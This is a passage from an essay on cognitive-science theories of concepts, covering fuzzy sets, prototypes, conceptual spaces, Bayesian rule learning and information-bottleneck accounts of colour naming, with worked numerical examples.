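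Even if the exemplar model makes good predictions, it has two problems as a definition of a concept. First, if a concept is a set of remembered examples, no two people share the concept "bird", because no two people have seen the same birds. Second, the model assumes that each memory is already labeled. In an experiment the psychologist supplies the labels, but a definition of "bird" must specify what makes a memory of a sparrow a memory of a bird.

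### Fuzzy sets and the striped apple

In 1965, the engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed keeping sets but letting things belong to them by degrees. A fuzzy set gives each thing x a degree of membership μ(x) between 0 and 1. According to *Fuzzy Concept Combination* (Douven, 2021), the degree for "not A" is 1 − μ_A(x), and the degree for "A and B" is the smaller of μ_A(x) and μ_B(x). If Ann is tall to degree 0.8 and athletic to degree 0.6, she is tall and athletic to degree 0.6. For "A or B", one of Zadeh's rules takes the larger of the two degrees.

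Critics have asked what a degree of 0.6 means. Douven quotes the philosopher Susan Haack's complaint that fuzzy logic is itself "a vague logic". The degree could mean that 60% of people would say the item belongs to the concept, but Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, points out that this figure can mix people who are unsure with people who are certain but disagree, as the answers about bookends did. The degree can instead be calculated from how close an item is to typical cases. Douven reports that this method closely predicted people's judgments of how blue various shades were, and of how far various shapes counted as vases or bowls. This gives the degrees for single concepts a meaning, but it does not show that Zadeh's rules combine them correctly.

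Osherson and Smith (1981), in *On the adequacy of prototype theory as a theory of concepts*, attacked the combination of prototypes and fuzzy sets. Their best-known case is an apple with stripes, and one can set out the argument like this:

1. The degree to which a thing belongs to a concept is its typicality, meaning its closeness to the prototype.
2. The degree to which it belongs to "striped apple" is the smaller of its degrees for "striped" and "apple".
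3. So nothing can be a better example of a striped apple than it is of an apple.
4. But an apple with stripes is a poor example of an apple and an excellent example of a striped apple.
5. So either typicality is not degree of membership, or the minimum rule is wrong.

Suppose a striped apple scores 0.4 as an apple and 0.7 as a striped thing. The minimum rule gives it the lower score, 0.4, as a striped apple, when it should score close to 1. Osherson and Smith relied at first on their own intuitions about such cases, but Hampton cites later experiments that found the effect in people's ratings.

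A different formula for "and" does not obviously help. Douven lists several that mathematicians have proposed, including the product of the two degrees, which would give 0.28. The main family of such formulas, which includes the product, never gives a result higher than the minimum. A simple average would give 0.55, still lower than the apple's score as a striped thing.

Osherson and Smith also showed that fuzzy logic mishandles contradictions. If a man is tall to degree 0.5, he is also not tall to degree 0.5, so the minimum rule makes "he is tall and not tall" half true when it should be false.

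A defender of prototypes can answer the striped apple example by combining prototypes instead of scores. The prototype of an apple includes an expected colour, red or green. Adding "striped" replaces that expectation and leaves the shape and taste unchanged, so an apple with stripes matches the new prototype very well. This works when the modifier changes a feature that the noun's prototype already includes. It is less clear how it would work for "pet fish", where what people know about pets conflicts with what they know about fish.

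### One function or two

The philosopher Hans Kamp and the linguist Barbara Partee replied in *Prototype theory and compositionality* (1995) by replacing fuzzy logic with a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. Suppose that every man over 180 cm is clearly tall, every man under 170 cm is clearly not, and the cases in between are open. A cut-off anywhere in that range would settle the open cases. For a man of 172 cm, "he is tall and not tall" is false wherever the cut-off goes, so the theory counts it as false. His degree of tallness is the share of possible cut-offs that make him tall, which is 0.2 if the cut-offs are spread evenly.

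This removes the problem with contradictions but not the one with the apple. Any way of drawing the boundaries that makes something a striped apple also makes it an apple, so it can never be a striped apple to a higher degree than it is an apple. Kamp and Partee concluded that membership and typicality need separate functions. An apple with stripes belongs fully to both concepts, but it is much more typical of "striped apple" than of "apple". On this view, Osherson and Smith were wrong to accept that typicality is degree of membership.

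There are other reasons to distinguish vagueness from having a prototype. *Vagueness and linguistics* points out that "tall" has borderline cases but no prototype, because there is no natural limit to how tall a thing can be, while "grandmother" has a prototype but isn't vague.

Hampton accepts that there are two functions but argues that both depend on one scale of similarity. A high note on a piano illustrates this. Everyone agrees that the top two notes are high, and everyone agrees that one is higher than the other, but nobody infers that the two judgments rest on different properties of sound. In his threshold model, typicality keeps rising with similarity S, while membership stays at 0 below some lower limit L and at 1 above an upper limit H. Between the limits it follows a smooth curve:

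M = 2[(S − L)/(H − L)]² in the lower half of the range, and
M = 1 − 2[(H − S)/(H − L)]² in the upper half.

If the limits are 2 and 6, an item with a similarity of 3 has a degree of membership of 0.125, and one with a similarity of 5 has a degree of 0.875. A penguin with a similarity of 7 and a robin with a similarity of 9 both have a degree of 1, but the robin is more typical.

Hampton also argues that supervaluation still needs similarity. Height determines the order in which men qualify as tall. People respect that kind of order in simple cases. When they judged pairs of colours between blue and purple, they violated it only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. But no single measurement puts fruits in order. If tomatoes are better candidates for being a fruit than pumpkins are, the natural explanation is that tomatoes more closely resemble typical fruit.

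Hampton is right that the striped apple does not refute prototypes, because a theory can use similarity for both judgments without equating them. But he deliberately sets aside the cases in which similarity and classification diverge, such as the chemically altered bird in Rips's experiment. He suggests that similarity could include similarity of causes. If so, the theory needs to specify which causes count and how much, or it could fit any result.

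### How the candidates fare on the seven tests

| Test | Rule | Prototype | Stored examples | Fuzzy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Graded and unstable membership | No | Yes, if the threshold varies | Yes | Grades, but not changed answers |
| 2. Typicality apart from membership | No | In part | In part | No |
| 3. Combination | New phrases, but by set logic | In part | No | New phrases, but wrong degrees |
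| 4. Context and purpose | In part | In part | In part | No |
| 5. Differences between people | No | No | No | No |
| 6. Causes and origins | Too strictly | Only as added features | Only as added features | No |
| 7. Abstract and evaluative concepts | No | No | No | No |

Prototypes and stored examples pass only part of the second test because they cannot fully account for concepts such as "even number". They can explain why 8 seems a better even number than 798. But 798 and 799 are so similar in size and appearance that no threshold on that kind of resemblance will include 798 and exclude 799. A theorist could add divisibility by two as a feature and give it overriding weight, but that amounts to adopting the rule. The rule gives every even number the same status, so some other part of the mind must produce the typicality ratings.

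Rules and fuzzy sets give an answer for any new combination of concepts, but often not the answer people give. Under Zadeh's maximum rule, an item's degree of membership in "a fruit or a vegetable" is never higher than its degree in whichever of the two it fits better, so the rule cannot fit the mushroom in Hampton's study. Stored examples do worse on new combinations, since someone who has never seen a striped apple has no examples of one to compare things with. They have much the same problem with categories that people make up on the spot, such as things to save from a fire, where a rule or an ideal (say, whatever is most valuable and easiest to carry) does better. Attention weights, however, give a natural account of how a familiar concept shifts with context.

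All four candidates allow two people to have different rules, prototypes, memories or degrees. But none limits how much the two can differ and still share a concept, or explains why people overestimate how many others agree with them.

The same gap explains why these accounts fail on evaluative concepts. In the dispute over how to split the $80, one person's rule is equal shares and the other's is pay by the hour. If the rule is the concept, they have two different concepts, so they don't contradict each other when one says a split is fair and the other says it isn't. But they clearly think they disagree. The same problem arises if their concepts are different prototypes of fairness or different sets of remembered examples.

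Finally, all these models need features or distances as input, and somebody has to choose them. Feldman fixed the features of his amoebas in advance. The choice of features affects a concept's complexity. For example, "large or dark, but not both" takes four literals in terms of size and shade, but it would take only one for a mind that had a single feature for that combination. As Hampton remarks, one can describe an object in infinitely many ways, so the object does not determine which features belong in the description. Psychologists often get their distances by asking people how similar things are, or by recording which things people confuse. These data come from people who already have the concepts, so a model that starts from them assumes part of what a definition has to explain.

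## Concepts as regions in a space of similarity

Prototype and exemplar models take a set of distances as given. The Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors centred his theory on the space in which those distances are measured. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he proposed that people represent things as points in a space, with similar things close together, and that a concept is a region of that space.

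### Dimensions, domains and convex regions

The axes of the space are quality dimensions, which are ways in which things can differ, such as weight, temperature or pitch. Dimensions are integral if a thing with a value on one must also have a value on the others. For example, anything with a hue must also have some brightness and saturation. Hue and height are separable, because one can specify either without the other. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all the rest, so hue, saturation and brightness make up the domain of colour. A conceptual space consists of one or more domains and a measure of distance, usually

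d(A, B) = (Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two things' values on dimension i. Setting p to 2 gives the ordinary straight-line distance, called Euclidean. Setting p to 1 gives the city-block distance, which adds up the differences. Two things that differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on another are 5 units apart on the first measure and 7 on the second.

A region is convex if every point between two of its members is also a member. Gärdenfors claims that a natural property, such as red, is a convex region of one domain, so any shade between two reds is itself red. A natural concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste. The concept also includes a weight for each domain's importance and information about how the regions are correlated.

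### From prototypes to regions

Suppose a child remembers the width and height, in centimetres, of one prototype for each of three kinds of container: a cup at (8, 8), a bowl at (16, 8) and a vase at (8, 24). The child gives any new container the name of the nearest prototype. A container 10 cm wide and 12 cm tall is about 4.5 units from the cup, 7.2 from the bowl and 12.2 from the vase, so the child calls it a cup.

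This rule divides the plane into three cells, called a Voronoi tessellation. Cups and bowls meet at a width of 12 cm, cups and vases meet at a height of 16 cm, and bowls and vases meet along the line where height equals half the width plus 10. A point x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q when Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ)² < Σ(xᵢ − qᵢ)². Expanding both sides cancels the xᵢ² terms, so the border between p and q is a straight line. Cutting a plane along straight lines always leaves convex pieces, so the cells are convex.

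The child can now classify any container with only six stored numbers. Gärdenfors and Holmqvist, in *Concept Formation in Dimensional Spaces* (1994), define the prototype as the average of the examples a learner has seen, so a few examples can fix a whole region. Later examples move the prototype and the region's borders. If the child has seen three cups that average (8, 8), and someone then calls a 12-by-12 mug a cup, the prototype moves to (9, 9). The rule can also allow for some concepts being broader than others, as "duck" covers a greater variety of birds than "ostrich". Gärdenfors and Holmqvist subtract a constant from each squared distance, with a larger constant for a broader concept. This moves the borders but keeps them straight.

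Communication provides another argument for convexity. Suppose a speaker sees a colour and sends one of a few words, the hearer picks a colour, and both score higher the closer the hearer's choice is to the original. Gerhard Jäger and Robert van Rooij showed that this game has a stable solution in which the words divide the colours into Voronoi cells. However, Strößner points out in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces* that Jäger's evolutionary argument for convexity does not easily extend to nouns such as "apple", which cover several domains.

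### Does convexity follow?

Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (2016), argues that prototypes support only a weaker condition than convexity, namely that a concept's region is star-shaped, meaning it contains every point between the prototype and any other member. Prototype theory implies this because making a cup more like the typical cup cannot stop it being a cup. But it does not imply convexity, which would also require everything between two unusual cups to be a cup.

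The Voronoi rule can produce regions that are not convex if distances are multiplied by a different weight for each concept. Suppose two prototypes lie at 0 and 6 on a single dimension, and distances to the second count double. The second concept then covers everything from 4 to 12, and the first covers two separate stretches, below 4 and above 12. City-block distance can also produce non-convex regions. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (8, 4), the points (5, 0) and (1, 8) are both closer to the first, but (3, 4), halfway between them, is closer to the second.

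Psychologists often use city-block distance for separable dimensions. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) points out that under this distance the only convex regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. This matters for any concept that covers several domains, because a box cannot capture a correlation such as the tendency of older children to be taller. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) therefore replaces convex regions with star-shaped ones, which can represent correlations.

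In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors accepts most of Hernández-Conde's geometry but replies that he offered convexity as a prediction, not a necessary truth. He says it is stronger than any prediction of prototype theory and has empirical content because it could prove false. He also knows of no data that favour weighting distances as Hernández-Conde suggests. His reply is a fair defence of convexity as a scientific hypothesis, but most of the evidence for it comes from colour and other perceptual domains. Until someone tests convexity on concepts such as "tool" or "promise", a definition of concepts cannot take it for granted.

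### Measuring the space

Testing convexity requires knowing where things lie in people's similarity spaces. In 1962 Roger Shepard published a method, now called non-metric multidimensional scaling, that infers these positions from judgments of similarity. A computer places the items at random, then moves them until the order of the distances between them matches the order of the judgments as closely as possible. If the match is poor, the researcher adds a dimension. Four equally dissimilar items, for example, need three dimensions, where they form the corners of a triangular pyramid. When Shepard applied the method to ratings of 14 colours, it arranged them in a circle much like a colour wheel.

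Such a map has no natural axes, because rotating it changes none of the distances. A researcher also can't derive the space directly from objects' physical measurements. Gärdenfors and Holmqvist drew shells using three numbers that control how a shell coils and widens. Before testing how people classify the shells, they ran pilot studies to measure how far apart people perceive the shells to be. These perceived distances differed from the distances between the numbers.

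The largest measurement of this kind uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects. Zheng, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, showed online workers three photographs at a time and asked which was the odd one out. The third object provides a context, so people may pair a tomato with lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because both can be thrown. The researchers collected judgments on 1.45 million of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets, or 0.14%.

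Their model gives each object i a list of numbers xᵢ, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product, Sᵢⱼ = Σ_f xᵢ_f xⱼ_f, where f runs over the dimensions. The probability that people pair i with j and leave out k is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "food" and "red", and that a tomato scores (1, 2), milk (2, 0) and lipstick (0, 2). The similarity is 4 for tomato and lipstick, 2 for tomato and milk, and 0 for milk and lipstick. The model then gives a probability of 0.87 that someone will pick milk as the odd one out.

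The researchers started with 90 dimensions and searched for the numbers that made people's choices most probable, with a penalty on large values that pushed most of them towards zero. Forty-nine dimensions remained, and the median object used 14 of them. Because the numbers cannot be negative and most are near zero, rotating the axes would make the solution worse, so each axis can have a meaning. Some seem to measure how strongly an object belongs to a category, such as animals or food, and others whether it has a property, such as being metal or red. The dimensions depend partly on the random starting point of the fit. When the researchers repeated it from other starting points, about 39 dimensions on average matched closely between any two runs.

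The model predicted 64% of new choices, where guessing would give 33% and people's own disagreements limit any model to about 67%. Predicted and measured similarities correlated at 0.90 for 48 objects on which the researchers collected every possible triplet. The model predicted typicality less well. Zheng and colleagues scored each object by its similarity to the average of its category and compared the scores with published typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for weapons and 0.55 for fruit, but −0.14 for animals.

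Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) developed the analysis further in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*. People gave most of the 49 dimensions consistent labels, and six to eleven dimensions per object were enough for 95 to 99% of the model's performance, as Riesenhuber (2020) reports in *How the mind sees the world*. Hebart, Contier and colleagues then enlarged the collection to 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people in *THINGS-data* (2023). The number of dimensions rose to 66, partly because mixed dimensions split (for example, "green" separated from "plant-related"), but accuracy stayed at 64%.

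In the larger study, disagreements between people limited any common model to about 68% accuracy, but a person who saw the same triplet twice gave the same answer about 86% of the time. The repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so memory may have raised that figure. Even so, individuals seem to have stable differences that an average space cannot represent. As with prototypes, this makes it unclear when two people share a concept.

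These dimensions depend on which objects people judge and what question they are asked. The original model used one photograph per object, and *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* notes that a red apple may therefore have represented all apples. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the method to 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "repetitive". In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, different groups judged the same 190 objects by appearance, by function or by where one would find them, and the researchers built a separate model from each set of answers.

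### How regions combine

*Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (Bolt, Coecke and colleagues, 2017) uses category theory, the mathematics of systems and the processes that connect them, to build the meaning of a phrase from its grammar. In "chickens cross roads", each noun has the type n. The verb has the type nʳ s nˡ, which means that it forms a sentence, s, when it has a noun on each side. In the full string n (nʳ s nˡ) n, the left noun cancels with nʳ and the right noun cancels with nˡ, leaving s.

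Each step of the grammar corresponds to a step in the geometry. "Chickens" and "roads" are convex regions in a space of nouns, and "cross" is a convex set of triples of subject, outcome and object. Cancelling the nouns means keeping the triples whose subject is in the chicken region and whose object is in the road region. The outcomes in those triples form another convex region, which is the meaning of the sentence.

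This explains how a finite vocabulary can give meanings to endless new phrases, but it does not by itself predict what people will accept. If "sport which is a game" is the overlap of two regions, it excludes chess for anyone who says that chess is not a sport, just as set logic does. An adjective can instead be a relation that moves the noun's region, which might suit "striped apple", but then a theorist must specify a separate relation for each adjective. "Or" creates a different difficulty, because two convex regions together may not form a convex one. Filling in the space between them restores convexity and adds things that belong to neither region. That might explain why people call a mushroom "a fruit or a vegetable" more readily than they call it either one, but it would not explain why people sometimes leave members out.

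In *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), Tull and colleagues add graded membership by defining a concept as a function that gives each point a degree from 0 to 1. Convexity then becomes the requirement that a point between two others have a degree at least as high as the lower of theirs, which *Formalising and Learning a Quantum Model of Concepts* (2023) calls quasi-concavity. Graded membership fits borderline cases, but quasi-concavity rules out a concept with two separate peaks. The concept of a spoon would break this condition if small metal spoons and large wooden spoons are both more typical than the spoons in between.

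A further problem arises when a concept links domains, such as colour and shape. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), a neural-network model, covers only concepts that treat each domain separately and multiply the results. No such concept can include red circles and blue squares but exclude red squares. The quantum model of Tull and colleagues can represent such links. It describes each domain by a space of quantum states and a concept by a measurement. This measurement may be entangled, meaning that it does not split into a separate measurement for each domain. The mathematics does not require quantum processes in the brain. With four domains of the smallest possible size, a general joint measurement needs 256 parameters, compared with 16 for separate measurements. An ordinary joint probability distribution can also link colour to shape, so such links alone are not a reason to use quantum theory.

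The physicist Diederik Aerts used quantum probability for a different purpose, to fit Hampton's data on combined concepts. In his basic model, μ(A) and μ(B) are the proportions of people who accept an item in each category, and the proportion who accept it in the combination is

½[μ(A) + μ(B)] + I,

where I is an interference term, borrowed from the physics of waves. Ordinary probability has no such term, so this formula can allow more people to accept an item in "A and B" than in A alone. But I depends on an angle that the theorist may choose separately for each item. If 40% of people accept an item as an A and 60% as a B, the formula can give any result from 0.01 to 0.99. A perfect fit then shows very little unless something else determines the angle. The formula is not infinitely flexible, because I must be zero if nobody accepts the item in one of the categories. For the mushroom, which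 nobody called a fruit and half called a vegetable, it gives 0.25, when the observed figure was 0.90. Later versions add further parameters.

### Whether similarity is a distance

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Amos Tversky attacked the geometric approach by arguing that human judgements of similarity break all three conditions that any distance must meet. The first is that a thing is at distance zero from itself, but people recognise some identical pairs as identical more reliably than others. The second is that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, but people would rather say that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea, and they rate the first similarity higher. The third is that going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly, but people find Jamaica similar to Cuba because of location, and Cuba similar to Russia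 (then the Soviet Union) because of politics, while seeing almost no similarity between Jamaica and Russia.

Tversky's alternative compares sets of features:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how much a set of features matters. Suppose f counts features. North Korea and China share two, one belongs only to North Korea, and eight belong only to China. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is −0.4 and that of China to North Korea is −4.6. The order matters because people give more weight to the distinctive features of the country they are describing.

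The three violations are not equally serious. Similarity ratings are not in units of distance, so a constant can be added to every distance between different items, and a large enough constant makes the Jamaica example satisfy the third condition. Defenders of geometry can also say that people attend to different dimensions in different comparisons. The odd-one-out model produces such shifts without changing any object's position, because the third object affects which shared dimensions decide the choice. The model measures similarity with a dot product, which is not a distance, and Zheng and colleagues found that Euclidean distance fitted people's choices slightly worse. But a dot product is still the same in both directions, and the odd-one-out task cannot detect asymmetry because people are never asked which object they are comparing with which.

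Geometric models can explain asymmetry by adding another factor to distance, such as a bias towards prominent items, but then distance alone no longer determines similarity.

### Concepts that resist the geometry

Some apparent counterexamples to convexity fail. Hernández-Conde objected that swans are black or white but not grey, and that the outline of an apple is not convex. Gärdenfors answers that colour does not determine whether a bird is a swan, so a grey or yellow one would still count. For apples, he claims only that any shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape. He admits that nobody can test this directly until someone specifies the space of shapes. *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) treats that space as itself a conceptual space.

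Other concepts are harder to represent as convex regions. "Even number" is not convex on the number line, because 3 lies between 2 and 4 but is not even. Relational concepts such as "uncle" do not apply to single points, because a man's size, shape and colour do not determine whether he is an uncle. A theorist can instead represent a relation as a region in a space of pairs. "Larger than" is convex in such a space, because averaging two pairs in which the first thing is larger gives another such pair. But "different in size from" is not convex, because the sizes differ in the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) but are equal in the pair halfway between them, (1.5, 1.5).

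Convexity also depends on the choice of dimensions. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. In a space of hue and time, "green" is convex and "grue" is not. If one relabels the hues so that green and blue change places on that date, the reverse is true. Convexity could therefore explain why people have the concept "green" and not "grue" only if there is a reason to prefer the usual dimensions.

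Gärdenfors holds that human psychology determines the dimensions of the space. Gärdenfors and Holmqvist suggest that some dimensions, such as colour and pitch, are innate and that people learn others, but they say they cannot give a complete list of even the perceptual ones. In *What Are Natural Concepts?*, Douven and Gärdenfors propose that natural concepts are the cells of a well-designed similarity space, which is easy to learn and remember and whose concepts are easy to tell apart. This proposal helps to choose regions in a given space, but does not settle where the space comes from.

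Measurement can supply dimensions that predict people's choices, as the THINGS data show, but it does not remove the circularity. One of the strongest dimensions that Zheng and colleagues found measures how animal-like something is. Defining "animal" as a region at the high end of that dimension would use the concept to define itself.

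## Concepts as short programs and compressed descriptions

"Even number" and "uncle" are hard to represent as regions, but a programmer can write a test for either in one line. A number is even if dividing it by two leaves no remainder, and a man is someone's uncle if he is the brother of one of that person's parents. Some psychologists therefore hold that a concept resembles a short program in an internal "language of thought". This revives the idea that concepts are rules, but adds a grammar for combining simple expressions into complex ones and assumes that a learner considers many candidate programs at once and gives each a probability.

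### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum studied the second change with a game about the numbers from 1 to 100. A hidden program accepts some of the numbers. The player sees a few of the accepted numbers, chosen at random, and judges which others the program would accept.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Powers of two" fits them, but so does "even numbers". By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing examples X is proportional to p(h) × p(X | h). The first term is the prior, which is how probable h was beforehand. The second is the probability of getting those examples if h is right. If h covers |h| numbers and fits all n examples, then

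p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ.

If a hypothesis h fails to cover an example, the probability of the examples under h is zero. There are fifty even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, excluding 1. Before priors are taken into account, four examples that are all powers of two therefore favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. If the program accepted every even number, four random picks would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. Tenenbaum calls this preference for the smaller set the size principle.

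To judge a new number, the player adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses that include it. If these two hypotheses were the only ones and started out equally probable, a player who had seen only 16 would give 10 a probability of about 0.11. After all four examples, the probability would fall to about 0.0002. The same calculation therefore gives a graded answer after one example and something close to a strict rule after four.

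Eight people played the game and rated 30 test numbers. After seeing 16 alone, they gave most numbers similar ratings, though they rated 8 above 9, and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly all their ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for other numbers. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, the ratings fell with distance from the examples. Tenenbaum's model accounted for 91% of the variance in the ratings. A version based on similarity alone accounted for 74%, and one that always used the most specific rule accounted for 47%.

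In a second task, people saw photographs of one or three objects with a made-up name, such as "blicket", and picked out the other blickets. After seeing one dalmatian they generalised by similarity, and after seeing three they mostly kept to dalmatians. The model accounted for 98% of the variance in this task. On this evidence, rules and stored examples, which had looked like rival theories, may describe the same learner given different amounts of data.

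The approach also explains why similarity can depend on the order of comparison, a fact Tversky had used against geometric models. With the same two hypotheses, someone who has seen only 16 gives 10 a probability of 0.11, but someone who has seen only 10 gives 16 a probability of 1, because only "even numbers" covers 10. Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths later showed that a general Bayesian account includes both Shepard's spatial model and a version of Tversky's.

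### Rules with a grammar

Tenenbaum's model chose from a list of 5,083 sets of numbers, all but 33 of which were runs of consecutive numbers, such as 15 to 24. No list could cover every concept people can form, so a more general theory needs a way to generate hypotheses. Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) take up an older idea from psychology, that people build rules such as "large and red and round" from simpler concepts or perceptual features.

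A grammar can also supply the priors. Suppose each extra feature in a rule makes it ten times less probable beforehand, and half of all large things are red. If every example so far has been large and red, the size principle favours "large and red" over "large" by a factor of two for each example. After three examples the factor is 8, which is too small to overcome the prior, but after four it is 16 and the longer rule becomes more probable. Such a learner finds short rules easier, as Feldman's participants did, but can still learn a long one from enough examples.

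A grammar lets people understand "striped apple" or "vet's uncle" without having met the phrase before. But if "and" keeps its logical meaning, the theory cannot explain why people deny that chess is a sport, then accept that it is "a sport which is a game". Whatever probabilities a learner gives to the candidate programs, a thing cannot be more likely to satisfy both A and B than to satisfy A. Averaging over programs makes membership a matter of degree but does not remove this limit. A defender could reply that the longer phrase leads people to interpret "sport" more loosely, but would then need to explain when this happens and how much looser the interpretation becomes.

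Programs handle causes better, because a program can describe how a thing comes to be the way it is. A program for "bird" might begin with the creature's parents, go on to its genes and growth, and end with feathers and a beak. In Rips's experiment, chemicals made a birdlike creature look like an insect. Looking like an insect is normally strong evidence that a creature is not a bird, but not for someone who knows of an accident that would make a bird look that way. If the change is instead an ordinary stage of growing up, no accident explains the new looks, and "insect" fits the creature's whole life better. People who disagree about whether a diet can change an animal's nature would have different causal programs, so they could disagree about Hampton's zebra. However, a psychologist who models such a case has to write the causal program first, and the model may fit well more because of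 that choice than because of the general theory.

The theory also needs a rule for when two programs are the same concept. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" correspond to different programs, as Peacocke's criterion requires. But "red and round" and "round and red" also correspond to different programs, even though nobody could learn anything from being told that they apply to the same things. If a concept is instead the learner's full set of probabilities over programs, hardly any two people share a concept.

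Evaluative concepts such as "fair" pose a different problem. When players of the number game disagree, there is a right answer, because the game has a hidden program. When a child is learning "dog", the way other people use the word can settle most disagreements. The dispute over how to split the $80 has no hidden program to settle it, and other people's use of "fair" would not settle it either.

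### Which expressions are short

The size principle does not by itself explain why the model selects "powers of two". Tenenbaum mentions a rival, "all powers of two, except 32 or 4". It covers only the four numbers in the example, so the size principle favours it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. The model cannot select the rival because it is not on Tenenbaum's list of hypotheses.

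A language of thought would give the rival a low prior because its expression is longer. But length depends on the primitives, the basic terms that the language combines to express everything else. Suppose "quix" were a primitive that covered just 2, 8, 16 and 64. The rival would then be one word long, and "powers of two" would become "quix, or 4, or 32".

Some argue that every choice of primitives is arbitrary, but Steven Piantadosi and others treat the choice as an empirical question and ask which primitives best predict what people find easy to learn. The answer could reveal which concepts human beings start with, just as experiments on colour reveal the dimensions of colour vision. But another kind of mind could apply the resulting definition only after copying the human list of primitives.

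Tenenbaum also relied on human judgments to choose his hypotheses. He based his sets of numbers on an analysis of how similar the digits 0 to 9 seem to people, and he built the hypotheses for the blicket task by clustering objects according to people's judgments of their similarity. A cluster corresponding to "dog" was therefore available before the model was given its first example of a blicket. The model explains very well how a learner works out which existing grouping a new word refers to, but it explains much less about where the groupings come from.

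### Words as an efficient code

Another way to make "short description" precise is to count bits instead of symbols. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, treats a set of categories as a code that should use few bits but still keep enough information about whatever matters. Its basic quantity is mutual information, I(A; B), the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B.

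Suppose a speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word for it, and a listener tries to picture the colour. Let M be what the speaker means, W the word, and Y the colour in the world. Because colour vision is imprecise, M is a probability distribution over nearby colours. The complexity of the vocabulary is I(M; W), and its accuracy is I(W; Y). The best vocabulary makes

I(M; W) − β I(W; Y)

as small as possible, where β sets how much accuracy is worth.

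For example, eight equally common shades might form four pairs, with the two shades in each pair too similar to tell apart. A separate word for each shade uses 3 bits but conveys only 2, because the third bit distinguishes shades that look the same. One word for each pair uses 2 bits and conveys 2. A single word for all eight uses and conveys 0 bits. The three scores are 3 − 2β, 2 − 2β and 0, and lower is better, so four words always beat eight, and they beat one word whenever β is above 1. Real shades blend gradually into their neighbours, and as β rises the best vocabulary gains categories in steps.

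Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, compared this ideal with real languages. Their main data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and they added data from American English. They represented the meaning of each chip as a bell-shaped distribution in a standard model of human colour perception, and found the value of β that brought each language closest to the optimum.

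On their measure, where 0 is optimal, the languages averaged 0.18. An earlier theory, which measures complexity by the number of common colour terms, gave an average of 0.70. The average was also 0.18 when they compared each language with the best possible vocabulary of equal complexity, which suggests that the good result does not depend on choosing β separately for each language. The optimal vocabularies also resembled the real ones, with an average dissimilarity of 0.18, compared with 0.47 under the earlier theory. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), a longer paper, also concludes that colour naming is close to optimal and that efficiency explains much of the variation between languages.

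An optimal vocabulary in this theory can have soft boundaries, with speakers using different words for the same borderline shade. The theory therefore offers an explanation for graded and unstable membership, the first of the seven findings. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the analysis beyond colour. Its sequence of efficient animal vocabularies reproduced parts of the order in which, according to a proposal by the anthropologist Cecil Brown, languages acquire names for kinds of animal.

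In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) used computer simulations to study how languages might become efficient. Each generation learned its words from the last, and speakers used the words to communicate. Together, these two pressures produced vocabularies that were efficient and similar to human ones. Either pressure alone produced such vocabularies less clearly, as did the greater ease of learning convex categories, which matters for Gärdenfors's theory.

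However, efficiency cannot be what makes a concept human. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks developed vocabularies that balance complexity and accuracy much as human languages do. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that this efficiency comes from communicating with discrete signals and does not depend on human biology. Efficiency is therefore a reason to expect some overlap between human and machine categories, but many different vocabularies can be equally efficient.

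The bottleneck also requires a choice of Y, which is what the words should convey. Zaslavsky and colleagues used perceived colour. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* instead groups the average colours of objects in photographs by how well they predict what the object is, such as an apple or a banana. It reports only partial success in matching the colour classes of natural languages. Vision science provides an obvious choice of Y for colour words, but there is no comparable science of what "game" or "promise" should convey.

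Finally, this is a theory about words, which may not match the concepts people have. Speakers whose language has one word for green and blue may still distinguish the two colours in thought.

### Whether human categories are inefficient

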